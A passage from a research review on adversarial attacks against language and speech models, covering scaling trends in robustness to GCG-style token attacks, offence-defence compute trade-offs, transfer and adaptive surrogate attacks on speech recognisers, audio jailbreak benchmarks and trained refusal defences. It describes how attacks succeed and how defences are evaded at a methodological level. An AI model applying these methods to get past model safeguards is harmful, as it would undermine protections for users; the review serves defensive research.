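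The Amazon method guards against this erosion by training on harmful questions again after every benign epoch. But with 160,000 benign clips, the model trains on 24 harmless examples for each attacked one, and goes through all of them before it trains on refusals again. The smaller model may lose some of its resistance in that time, which would explain why its safe answers fell from 22 to 13 even if it didn't overfit. If so, its safety should dip after each benign epoch and recover after each adversarial one. Alexos and colleagues report results only for the final models, and don't make clear which kind of epoch came last.

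The source of the benign answers may also matter. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning a text model on its own answers to harmless questions made it much less harmful than fine-tuning it on the answers supplied with the datasets. The answers in the Amazon benign data came from existing public collections.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The simplest useful test would swap the two models' training attacks, using 50 iterations for the 800-million-parameter model and 30 for the larger one. If the gap between their safety rates barely changed, the difference in training attacks would no longer be a plausible explanation for the gap.

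Isolating the effect of model size would require testing more models. Flan-T5 comes in five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, so researchers could attach the same audio encoder to each and test them all with the same attack. They could also stop safety tuning when each model reached the same safety rate on unaltered speech, so that the larger models would not start out safer. Training each size with several random seeds would show how much of any difference was due to chance, although each Flan-T5 size would still represent only one pretraining run.

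To study the benign data, researchers would have to change one property at a time. They could vary the number of different benign questions in the training data while holding the number of training steps and the ratio of benign to attacked clips constant, and vary the ratio in separate runs. Removing all refusals from the benign data would show whether the refusals caused the larger model's gains. Choosing benign questions by their distance from harmful ones would test whether the erosion that Roh and colleagues found also weakens adversarial training.

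The test set would also have to be larger. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between safety rates of 20% and 33% requires about 160 questions per model, and for rates of 61% and 71% it requires about 310. The 180 harmful questions that Peri and colleagues recorded in 2024 would have been enough to check the smaller model's peak at 50,000 clips.

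## Text models: attack effort against training effort

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained text models of many sizes for many lengths of time, then attacked each version with increasing effort. Most of the team worked at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and they presented the final version at ICML 2025. No one appears to have published a similar study of speech language models.

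The experiments used two families of open models. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so size is nearly the only difference between them. The Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, are newer and more capable, but their developers disclosed less about the training.

Six of the seven tasks have two possible answers. The model decides whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, whether two passwords match, which of two words is longer, which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, and which of two is more harmless. For these tasks, the team replaced the layer that picks the next token with one that picks a label. The seventh task, StrongREJECT, consists of harmful questions that a chat model should refuse.

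Using labels let the researchers include very small models. Even the smallest Pythia model sorted 98% of emails correctly, whereas only the Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters responded properly to over 90% of the harmful questions before any attack. An attack counted as a success only if the model had responded correctly without it.

All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the text, normally at the end. The weakest tries random strings until one works. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is a white-box attack and the closest text counterpart to PGD. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on 128 candidate strings and keeps the best. BEAST builds its string one token at a time without gradients.

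### Size alone gave uneven protection

Before adversarial training, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth of that size. Model size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were harder to attack on the harmlessness task but not on spam. On the harmful questions, attack success fell with every increase in model size, probably because those chat models had already had safety training.

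Chance explains some of this unevenness. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (July 2024), the first version of the study, Howe, Zajac and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same Pythia models saved at different points in the last tenth of pretraining. Robustness varied between these copies at least as much as it did across a tenfold change in model size. The backbones of the two Amazon speech models differed in size by less than a factor of four.

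A more recent test also found no steady benefit from larger models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked three reward models, which score the answers of other models. They had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and no known adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and an attack that inserts sentences worked better as the models grew.

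### Fewer attacked examples, more computation

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 training examples with GCG, added them to a pool of earlier ones, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool. They favoured recent examples and those with a high loss. They increased the attack from 8 iterations to 64 over the run, because weak attacks rarely succeeded against a model that had been through several rounds. They did this for Pythia at all sizes and for Qwen2.5 up to 7 billion parameters, but not for the refusal task.

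On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and accuracy on unaltered text usually held steady or improved.

Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because the extra arithmetic per example outweighed the reduction in examples. In the 2024 version, eight rounds on a model with 17.6 million parameters gave better protection than four rounds on one with 44.7 million, and took slightly less computation.

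Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put numbers on this trade-off by reanalysing the study's public data, with a method registered in advance. The question was how much adversarial training a Pythia spam classifier needs before 128 iterations of GCG succeed no more than 10% of the time. Canale fitted the answer with a power law:

training needed = a × N^α

where N is the number of parameters, a is a constant and α is the exponent.

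| Measure of training | Exponent α | Effect of a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | −0.42 | 0.4 times as many |
| Computation | 0.60 | 4 times as much |
| Computation as a share of pretraining | −0.40 | 0.4 times as large |

In the last row, adversarial training took about 0.3% of the pretraining computation for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest in the analysis, which has 2.6 billion parameters. This is the most encouraging result for developers, because a company that can afford to pretrain a large model can easily afford this much adversarial training.

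The exponent of 0.60 has a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78, and the estimates on three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49. But the training recipe changed with model size. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest 5 to keep the total computation similar, so the attacks grew stronger more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the effort measured for the small models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models all had the same recipe, but the interval for those four alone is −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the changing recipe lowered the exponent.

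### More attack computation, more success

Attack success changed far more regularly with the attacker's effort than with the model's size. The researchers measured effort as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model. Doubling a model's parameters doubles the computation needed both to pretrain it on the same text and to run one attack iteration, so a given number of iterations uses the same share at every Pythia size.

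They summarised each curve with a straight line:

log₁₀ [ p / (1 − p) ] = a × log₁₀ C + b

Here p is the attack success rate, p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, C is the attack computation, and a and b are fitted numbers. If a were 0.5, for example, four times the computation would double the odds, which would raise a success rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 50% to about 67%.

Adversarial training made attacks succeed less often. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of Pythia's pretraining computation succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. But more attack iterations still raised the success rate at every model size, so a low rate at one attack budget is weak evidence of a low rate at a larger budget.

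It is also not always safe to extrapolate a smooth curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied a different attack on text models, which tries altered versions of a prompt until one works. Earlier research had described the attack's success with a power law, whose exponent should stay constant, but the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at somewhere between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. A line fitted to the first few attempts would have badly underestimated the attack's success after many more.

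### The offence–defence slope

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation spent on adversarial training along the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows the computation an attacker then needs per input for a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means

A = k × Dˢ

where D is the training computation, A is the attack computation, k is a constant and s is the slope of the line. If the developer doubles D, the attacker has to multiply A by 2ˢ to get back to the same success rate. At a slope of 1, that means doubling too. Below 1, the attacker needs less than double.

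If the slope is 0.5 and the developer trains 16 times as long, the attacker needs √16 = 4 times the computation to cancel the improvement. The table gives the same calculation for other slopes.

| Slope | Attack computation that cancels 16 times the training |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times |
| 1 | 16 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times |

The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study, so if attackers and developers both double their computation, attackers succeed more often.

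Adversarial training can still be worthwhile, because the developer does it once, while attackers must spend computation on every attack. The training in these experiments also used little computation. With a slope of 0.5, a developer who started from 0.001% of pretraining computation and raised the share to 0.1% would increase the computation needed for an attack tenfold. Larger increases soon become impractical, since a hundredfold increase would take 10% of the pretraining computation and a thousandfold increase would take ten times the pretraining computation.

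The researchers tested each model on 500 examples, so the 2% threshold is about ten successes. An attacker who wants the answer to one particular question needs a much higher success rate, and the slope could be different at that rate.

### Attacks the training had not included

A developer can't train on every attack in advance, so the researchers tested the GCG-trained models on attacks that differed from GCG to varying degrees. Models of all sizes were robust to 128 iterations of GCG after training on at most 64. They were also robust to BEAST, a weaker attack, and the protection transferred equally well at every size.

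The position of the added tokens mattered more. In training, the tokens always came at the end of the text. When the attack put them 90% of the way through, the large models kept most of their protection, while the small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the attack put them at the beginning, training did not reliably protect models of any size. That last test takes a lot of computation, so the team ran it with only one random seed. The result is still discouraging, because the attack method was the same, GCG, and only the position of the tokens had changed.

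*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the early results, suggests that the models may have learned to ignore the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. This rule would work well against the attacks used in training but fail against adversarial tokens at the beginning.

Training on random strings and testing with GCG gave contradictory results in the two versions of the study. In 2024, Howe and colleagues reported that models above 100 million parameters gained strong protection, with attack success below 25% after four rounds, while attack success on smaller models stayed near 70% after ten. In the later version, the small models gained more, with attack success falling from above 95% to below 75%, and the large ones gained little. The early test used 10 iterations of GCG and the later ones up to 128, which may explain the reversal. In Canale's reanalysis, attack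 success under GCG never fell to 10% for any model trained on random strings. The lowest figures were between 15% and 35%.

Training against one kind of attack may make another kind more effective. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared the chat model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. The extra training cut the success rate of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, from 98% to 75%. The success rate of ready-made templates such as role-play fell only from 86% to 83%, while that of GCG rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute this to the difference between natural-language prompts and the odd token strings that GCG finds.

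### Could larger models reverse the advantage?

Howe and colleagues think the attacker's advantage might not last. On their plot, the lines for larger models sit higher and further to the left, so a given share of training provides more protection. If developers keep increasing both model size and adversarial training, and the lines keep shifting in that direction, attacks would eventually take more effort than defence, even though each line has a slope below 1.

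The paper's results are not entirely consistent on this point. It concludes that adversarial training becomes increasingly effective on larger models, but also reports that large models kept any initial advantage but did not extend it. These statements may be compatible, because the first is about computation and the second is about attack success rates. But if the large models' advantage was mostly there from the start, it depends on the same uneven effect of size that helped on film reviews and not on word length.

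Canale's exponent gives their view some support. The test attack always ran for 128 iterations, so the compute it used grew in proportion to model size. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much adversarial training to withstand an attack that used ten times as much compute. This evidence comes from the same experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also covers only that one attack length and spam classifiers no larger than 2.6 billion parameters.

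Results for chat models are less hopeful. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 that had ordinary safety training from their developer. They used 200 harmful requests and allowed up to ten steps per request.

| Parameters | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |

Larger models resisted GCG better, but size made almost no difference against the other two attacks. Reaching a 50% success rate with GCG took 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes roughly 15 times as much computation, and extra resistance accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.3. With templates, the computation rose by a factor of only 2.8.

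An attacker can also save compute by preparing the attack on a small model and then using it against a large one. GCG strings computed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded 15% of the time against Qwen3-8B. The success rate stopped rising after the first few steps, so this method needs little compute but has limited success.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) used language models as attackers and found a different kind of advantage for the defender. The attackers' success depended on the gap in general ability between attacker and target, and fell rapidly once the target was more capable. That would protect the strongest models from weaker attacking models, but not a small speech model from a strong one. Attackers also get access to better models over time.

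### What carries over to speech

Attack success depends on effort, so a single percentage can't describe a defence. This is the finding most likely to hold for speech. The Amazon results already fit it, since the adversarially trained model became steadily less safe as the attack's step size increased.

The sample efficiency of larger models would be valuable if it carried over to speech models, because recordings of people asking harmful questions are scarce. FAR.AI notes that this efficiency matters most when attacked examples are harder to get than computation, for instance when people have to produce them. But it may not carry over. In the Amazon experiment, the larger speech model gave fewer safe answers under attack than the smaller one when both were given the smallest amount of benign data.

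The slope itself is much harder to transfer. Howe and colleagues measured it only on classifiers, where an attack succeeds if it flips a label. A jailbreak has to produce an answer that is both harmful and useful, which should be harder for the attacker. The developer's job is harder too, because a chat model can resist attacks by refusing too much, which accuracy on spam classification doesn't measure. The refusal task would have been the best guide, but the team only attacked the models for that task and didn't adversarially train them.

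Attacks through sound also take less compute than attacks through text. By the study's estimates, a forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter and token, and a backward pass takes 4. A PGD iteration needs one of each, or 6 operations. A GCG iteration needs both as well, plus 128 forward passes to test its candidates, or 262 operations. On the same model and an input of the same length, a GCG iteration therefore takes about 44 times as much compute. Sound reduces the compute needed by both the attacker and the developer who trains on the attacks, so it isn't obvious which way the slope would change.

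Howe and colleagues suggest that finding attacks with less compute during training could shift the balance in the developer's favour. For text, this means altering the model's internal vectors, which can vary continuously, instead of the words. Zhang, Birrell and Ebrahimi (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, build on such methods by giving more weight to the examples on which the simulated attack does the most damage. They report much lower attack success with no loss of usefulness. Only the developer benefits from this shortcut in text, because someone typing a prompt has to choose whole tokens, whereas someone attacking a speech model can also make continuous changes to the audio.

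The Amazon tests showed that an attacker who uses sound can also offset adversarial training by taking larger steps, which make the perturbation louder but take no extra computation. A plot of computation alone would not show this, so a fair plot for speech would need a separate line for each level of loudness. Researchers could draw one by saving copies of a speech model throughout adversarial training and attacking each copy with PGD at several fixed signal-to-perturbation ratios, using enough iterations to reach the same success rate every time.

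## Speech recognisers: an attacker who copies the defence

An attacker can run more iterations, as in the experiments on text models, or use a better surrogate. In October 2026, Nafez and colleagues measured how much a better surrogate helps. They developed a form of adversarial training called TransferBreaker, applied it to four large speech recognisers in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, and attacked some of the defended models using surrogates trained with the same defence.

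Their attacks succeed if the recogniser writes any wrong words, and they do not jailbreak anything. The results still matter for speech language models, because many use the encoder of a public speech recogniser. According to *Whisper-AuT* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Whisper is a common choice, though the developers of Qwen3-Omni trained their own encoder from scratch. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) lists a recent model with a Whisper encoder, the 7-billion-parameter Covo-Audio. Access to the encoder can be enough for an attacker. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) steered the output of Qwen2-Audio without any access to its backbone.

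### Perturbations that survive fine-tuning

In the basic scenario, a company has privately fine-tuned a public recogniser, and the attacker uses the public original as the surrogate. Without querying the private model, the attacker runs 50 iterations of PGD on the original to compute a perturbation at least 27 decibels quieter than the speech. The attacker then plays the perturbed recording to the private model.

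Research on older recognisers suggested that such attacks would fail. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* identified six factors that stop perturbations from transferring when the attacker wants the recogniser to output a particular sentence. But *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) found strong transfer between recognisers pretrained on unlabelled speech. Perturbations prepared on two such models made six others, all trained on the same data as those two, output more than half of the attacker's chosen text. On four recognisers without this kind of pretraining, the figure was below 8%.

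Unrelated models are much harder to attack this way. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), four attacks prepared on recognisers of a different design left Whisper-small within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual word error rate of 4%. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, starts from the same weights the attacker has. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that jailbreak prompts for text models also transfer best from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned versions, and *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found a similar weakness in image models.

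Ordinary fine-tuning gave the speech recognisers little protection. Averaged over the four models and three languages, it cut the word error rate on clean speech from 24.5% to 16.4%, but the rate rose to 92.6% under attack. Nafez and colleagues describe the attack as close to white-box strength, although they report white-box attacks only on defended models. Fine-tuning two of the recognisers on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30 lowered the rate under attack by only 4 to 5 points, to about 82%.

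Some error rates exceeded 100% because invented words also count as errors. Whisper writes its transcript one token at a time, and when the sound becomes unreliable, it can continue with fluent text that has nothing to do with the recording. In one example, a Portuguese sentence about a late train became a subtitle credit that thanked people for watching. A reader of the transcript could not tell that an attack had taken place.

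Perturbations rarely transferred in the 2024 Amazon study, probably in part because each search stopped as soon as it found one that worked. Those attacks also had to produce a harmful answer, whereas any transcription error counts as a success against the speech recognisers here. The recognisers' high error rates therefore don't mean that jailbreaks would transfer as easily.

### Training on the expected attack

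TransferBreaker is based on a simpler idea than standard adversarial training. If the attacker will use the public original to perturb recordings, the company can do the same and train its private model to transcribe the perturbed recordings.

The gradients show what this does and doesn't achieve. Write tᵢ for the gradient of the private model's loss at sample i, and bᵢ for the gradient of the public model's loss. If a one-step attack on the public model moves each sample by a small amount e, the private model's loss becomes approximately

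L(x) + e × [ t₁ × sign(b₁) + t₂ × sign(b₂) + … + tₙ × sign(bₙ) ]

Training can shrink the sum in brackets by making the private model less sensitive, which reduces the tᵢ, or by making the signs of the two models' gradients disagree. If all the tᵢ are the same size and the signs agree at only half of the samples, the sum is zero. The private model then seems immune to the public model's perturbations, but it is exactly as sensitive as before to an attacker who knows its own gradients. Standard adversarial training penalises the private model's total sensitivity, whatever the public model's gradients are, so making the signs disagree doesn't reduce the penalty.

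Nafez and colleagues see the narrower aim as an advantage. They argue that standard adversarial training constrains a recogniser too much because it is meant to protect against every direction of attack, including many that an outsider could never find.

### Keeping the encoder's output steady

TransferBreaker also penalises changes in the encoder's output. Nafez and colleagues had noticed that recordings whose internal representation moved furthest under attack tended to have the most transcription errors, so they added a term that pulls the private encoder's output for a perturbed recording towards the public encoder's output for the clean version.

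The public encoder stays frozen as a fixed reference. If both sides of the comparison could change, training could minimise the term by making the encoder give the same output for every recording. But with a fixed reference, the term also penalises any drift in the private encoder from ordinary fine-tuning.

On Polish with Whisper-Medium, the term reduced the word error rate under attack from 28.4% to 24.2%. A version that used the private model's own clean output as the reference reached 26.6%. The term also cut by about two thirds a measure of how strongly perturbations shift the encoder's output.

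This part of the method would be the easiest to carry over to a speech language model. The backbone receives only what the encoder produces, so a perturbation that barely changes the encoder's output can barely affect the answer. Nafez and colleagues tested only recognisers, so it isn't known how well this would stop a jailbreak.

### Mixing gradients from two models

Some of the training perturbations use gradients from both the public and the private model, to find changes that harm both. The program rescales the two gradients to the same total size before adding them. The public model's gradient gets 95% of the weight in the first of ten iterations, and its share falls steadily to 50% in the last. The aim is to protect against weaknesses that survive fine-tuning, because an attacker's surrogate would probably share them.

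The complete loss for one recording is

L(f(x), y) + 4 × L(f(x + δ), y) + 2.5 × (1/d) × ‖ h(x + δ) − h₀(x) ‖²

Here x is the recording, y its correct transcript, f the private model and L the transcription loss. The private encoder outputs h, and the frozen public encoder outputs h₀, which has d values. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean speech. The second, with four times the weight, trains it to produce the correct transcript from the perturbed recording. The third limits changes in the encoder's output.

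For each perturbation δ, the program chooses at random whether to compute it on the public model alone or from the mixed gradients. Using both methods every time nearly doubled the training time, from 20.8 to 40.5 hours for Whisper-Medium, and lowered the error rate under attack by only 0.4 points.

### Results against the expected attacker

Nafez and colleagues trained every model on about 30 hours of speech per language and tested it on about 4 hours. The table gives word error rates averaged over all twelve combinations of model and language. In every case, the attack was prepared on the public original model.

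| Training | Clean speech | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (the public original) | 24.5% | 136.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

TransferBreaker did better than standard adversarial training in both columns, though it still got more than one word in four wrong under attack.

TransferBreaker also needed more computation. On a single consumer graphics card, one pass through the Polish data with Whisper-Medium took 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.91 with standard adversarial training and 5.20 with TransferBreaker. The increase is much larger than with the Amazon method because every recording is attacked here.

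Longer training doesn't explain TransferBreaker's lead. Doubling the length of standard adversarial training made it slightly longer in total than TransferBreaker's, but reduced the error rate under attack only from 44.0% to 41.5%. TransferBreaker reached 24.2% on the same task.

Cleaning the audio before transcription worked less well. Running a speech denoiser before the ordinarily fine-tuned Polish Whisper model left the error rate under attack at 64.2%. A stronger method, which uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the recording, lowered it to 51.8% but raised the error rate on clean speech from 9.6% to 23.1%.

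### The price on clean speech

Fine-tuning had reduced the error rate on clean speech by about 8 percentage points. Standard adversarial training reversed nearly half of that improvement, and TransferBreaker reversed just under a third. The increase in errors varied a lot between recognisers. For Portuguese, standard adversarial training raised the clean error rate of Whisper-Large-V3-Turbo only from 12.6% to 12.9%, but it raised the rate of Wav2Vec2, the smallest of the four, from 19.8% to 26.4%.

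Two other studies found that adversarial training increased errors on clean speech by a similar proportion. In *MIXPGD*, Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023) used PGD adversarial training on an older and much weaker English recogniser. Its clean error rate rose from 28.8% to 33.2%, while its error rate under a 100-step attack fell from 75.6% to 41.0%. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao and colleagues tested four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small, whose clean error rate rose from 4.75% to between 5.7% and 5.9%. Across the three studies, standard adversarial training increased the number of errors on clean English, Polish, Portuguese and Arabic speech by 15 to 24%.

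A different training method can reduce the loss of accuracy on clean audio. Huq and colleagues' method also accounts for how far an attack moves the recogniser's predictions from those it makes on clean audio, and its clean error rate was 29.0%, almost the same as without a defence. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022), a recogniser trained together with a denoiser had a clean error rate 1.17% higher than the undefended one.

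The defence can even reduce errors when recording conditions are poor. Nafez and colleagues compressed the Polish test recordings as a mobile phone network would. Whisper-Medium's error rate was 17.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.6% after TransferBreaker, and the other two recognisers also did better with the defence. With babble in the background, the defence improved those two recognisers but made Whisper-Medium slightly worse. A company that transcribes phone calls might therefore lose no accuracy by defending its model.

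### The attacker trains a copy

Nafez and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker who knows the whole TransferBreaker procedure but has neither the private model nor its training data. This attacker starts from the same public model as the company, applies the same defence using other recordings, and computes perturbations on the resulting surrogate. The company's data came from Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud, and the attacker's came from a collection of audiobooks.

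An attacker who copied the defence raised the TransferBreaker model's error rate from 24.2% to 44.1% for Polish on Whisper-Medium. The simplest version of the defence, trained only on attacks against the public model, had a slightly lower error rate than the full method against the expected attacker, at 22.4%, but this rose to 57.6% when the attacker adapted.

The next table averages the results for three recognisers in Polish and Portuguese, which is why some figures differ from the earlier averages.

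| Training | Clean speech | Attack from the public original | Attack from a defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | – |
| Standard adversarial training | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Attacks on the public model only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| The same, with a steady encoder output | 15.2% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| Full TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Training only on the public model's perturbations cut the error rate by 68 points against the attacker it was designed for, but half of that gain disappeared once the attacker copied the defence. The formula with the two sets of gradients implies such a loss, because the training partly moved the model's weaknesses to places where the public model's gradients don't point, and an attacker can find many of them again using a surrogate with the same training. The encoder term made almost no difference to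 the adaptive attack.

Adding the mixed gradients made the defence about 3 points worse against the expected attacker and 13 points better against the adaptive one. Even so, the full method's lead over standard adversarial training shrank from nearly 14 points against the expected attacker to about 2 against the adaptive one. A company that expects attackers to copy its defence would gain little from TransferBreaker's extra training time except better accuracy on clean speech.

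Even the 2-point lead is uncertain. Nafez and colleagues report no error bars, because repeating the training would have taken too much computation. They also don't make clear whether the surrogate used to attack standard adversarial training had the same defence. If it had TransferBreaker's defence instead, a better-matched surrogate might have raised the 45.0%.

Protection fell less than it did with the added noise in the 2024 Amazon study, where the attack success rate rose from 2.5% to 68.2% once the attacker accounted for the noise. Both versions of TransferBreaker still had far fewer errors under the adaptive attack than ordinarily fine-tuned models had under the weaker attack.

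### What the attacker needs to know

For Whisper-Medium and Wav2Vec2, Nafez and colleagues also tested attackers with still more knowledge. One had the company's own training data, so that the surrogate differed from the private model only in its random seed. Another had the private model itself and could run a full white-box attack. Averaged over both recognisers in Polish and Portuguese, the error rates of the TransferBreaker models were:

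| What the attacker has | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| The public original | 25.9% |
| The defence procedure and other recordings | 44.6% |
| The defence procedure and the private training data | 49.1% |
| The private model's weights | 57.8% |

Knowing the procedure accounts for almost 60% of the gap between the weakest and strongest attackers. Having the private data as well adds only about 4 points, so a company whose method is public gains little protection by keeping its recordings secret. Keeping the weights secret still helps, since even a surrogate trained on identical data fell about 9 points short of the white-box attack.

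In the white-box test, standard adversarial training had an average error rate of 57.6%, about the same as TransferBreaker's 57.8%. Training only on attacks against the public model did worse, at 65.6%. TransferBreaker's large advantage in the main results therefore depends on the attacker having only the public model. A developer who releases a model's weights would gain no extra robustness from TransferBreaker over standard adversarial training.

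Copying the defence also takes little compute. Training a Whisper-Medium surrogate on as much audio as the company used takes about 21 hours on one consumer graphics card. The attacker can then reuse the surrogate for any number of recordings, each of which needs only a short PGD run.

Running more iterations helped the attacker much less than using a defended surrogate. Against the defended Polish Whisper model, 1,000 PGD iterations on the public original produced an error rate of 22.5%, slightly below the 24.2% from the researchers' own 50-step attack. A long search can fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate, which makes it transfer less well. Across all the recognisers the researchers tested this way, none of the seven alternative attacks from the public original raised the error rate more than 3.6 points above that of their own attack, whereas a defended surrogate typically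 added about 20 points. Tests that vary only the number of iterations can therefore miss most of what an outside attacker could achieve.

The attack on the Polish models became slightly stronger when it combined six copies of the surrogate saved at different stages of training. Whisper-Medium's error rate rose from 44.1% to 46.4%, but the attack took about twelve times as much gradient computation.

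### Changes that the training left out

All of these attackers added a faint signal to the recording, the kind of change the models had trained on. Liao and colleagues tested their adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small with a different attack. It alters a separate network's internal representation of the speech and synthesises a new recording from it, so the changes to individual audio samples need not be small.

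Every attack was computed on the undefended public model, without copying the defence or taking it into account. The table gives word error rates on English speech.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.7–5.9% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% |
| A PGD variant designed to transfer | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% |
| Resynthesised speech | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% |

The defence worked very well against ordinary PGD but barely helped against resynthesised speech, even though people who transcribed the same kind of recordings got only 5.5% of the words wrong. The attacker didn't need an adversarially trained surrogate, because the defence's training had covered only perturbations added to the waveform.

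## Trained defences tested on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak audio

The adversarially trained speech recognisers withstood ordinary perturbations but not resynthesised speech. Speech language models face a wider range of attacks, including reworded requests and changes of voice, so a defence trained on some kinds must also work on others.

Most trained defences for these models learn from a fixed collection of recordings, whereas the Amazon method repeatedly runs a PGD search during training. A fixed collection can include attacks that no gradient search would produce, such as role-play. The results below are for fixed collections, so they can't show how a model trained with PGD would handle a reworded request.

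### The range of attacks

The benchmark *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) turned 246 harmful questions into eight kinds of jailbreak and tested them on 12 models. Four kinds were written jailbreaks converted to speech, and the other four were designed for audio models. The paper also tested five general-purpose defences, none designed for audio. Two filter the model's answers and three add a safety instruction to the prompt. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the models. The last column covers the plain questions and all eight attacks.

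| Defence | Plain harmful questions | Ready-made templates | Persuasive rewording | Repeated refinement by another model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 42.3% | 90.4% | 96.2% | 53.7% |
| Llama Guard filter | 0.4% | 24.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 35.7% |
| Azure filter | 12.6% | 26.1% | 84.2% | 80.6% | 43.1% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 11.9% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 84.4% | 43.7% |
| FigStep prompt | 9.2% | 21.7% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 40.5% |
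| AdaShield prompt | 9.4% | 26.1% | 57.2% | 75.9% | 34.1% |

Peng and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.3%, but the figures in the table give 14.3 percentage points. Either way, more than a third of attacks still succeeded on average. The best prompt, AdaShield, also lowered accuracy on a spoken quiz by up to 6.3%.

A defence's result on plain questions poorly predicted its result on jailbreaks. The Llama Guard filter stopped nearly every harmful answer to a plain question, but persuasive rewording still succeeded 82.1% of the time. Part of the difference arises because the attacker could try 40 rewordings per question and needed only one to work.

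### Moving harmful questions towards refusal

*Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents RRS, a method intended to make speech language models refuse more harmful questions without refusing more harmless ones. RRS works on the model's internal signals and needs no written answers to train on.

It starts from the observation that the Qwen models usually begin a refusal with the word "I", as in "I'm sorry". Just before the model writes its first word, its last layer produces a list of numbers v, and the model scores "I" as

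score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where the weights w are fixed. To find out which numbers matter for refusing, the researchers recorded v for harmful questions accompanied by an instruction to refuse, and for harmless questions without one. They took the average difference between the two and kept only the entries that raise the score most. For example, a difference of 0.4 with a weight of 0.5 adds 0.2 to the score, so it might be worth keeping. A difference of 0.2 with a weight of −0.3 lowers the score, so they would set it to zero. The result is a list s that points towards refusal.

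Training then gives each question a target:

harmful question: v₀ + s

harmless question: v₀ − s

Here v₀ is the original model's output for that question. The training reduces the squared distance between the model's new output and the target, and a penalty discourages large changes to the weights. The second target is meant to stop outputs for harmless questions from drifting towards refusal as well.

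The training set has 700 harmful questions in synthetic speech and 700 harmless ones, which GPT-4-Turbo made by changing one to three words in each harmful question. For example, "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" became a question about teaching the dog to befriend them. The training applied LoRA to the backbone, kept the audio encoder frozen, and took about 35 minutes on two A100 GPUs.

The next table uses the same questions to compare RRS with a simpler method that trains only the first word of the answer. The harmful requests were given as speech with a short written prompt.

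| Model | Harmful answers: original / first word / RRS | Over-refusal: original / first word / RRS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7% / 7.6% / 7.5% | 1.1% / 7.8% / 2.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1% / 2.6% / 5.9% | 1.3% / 10.1% / 2.1% |
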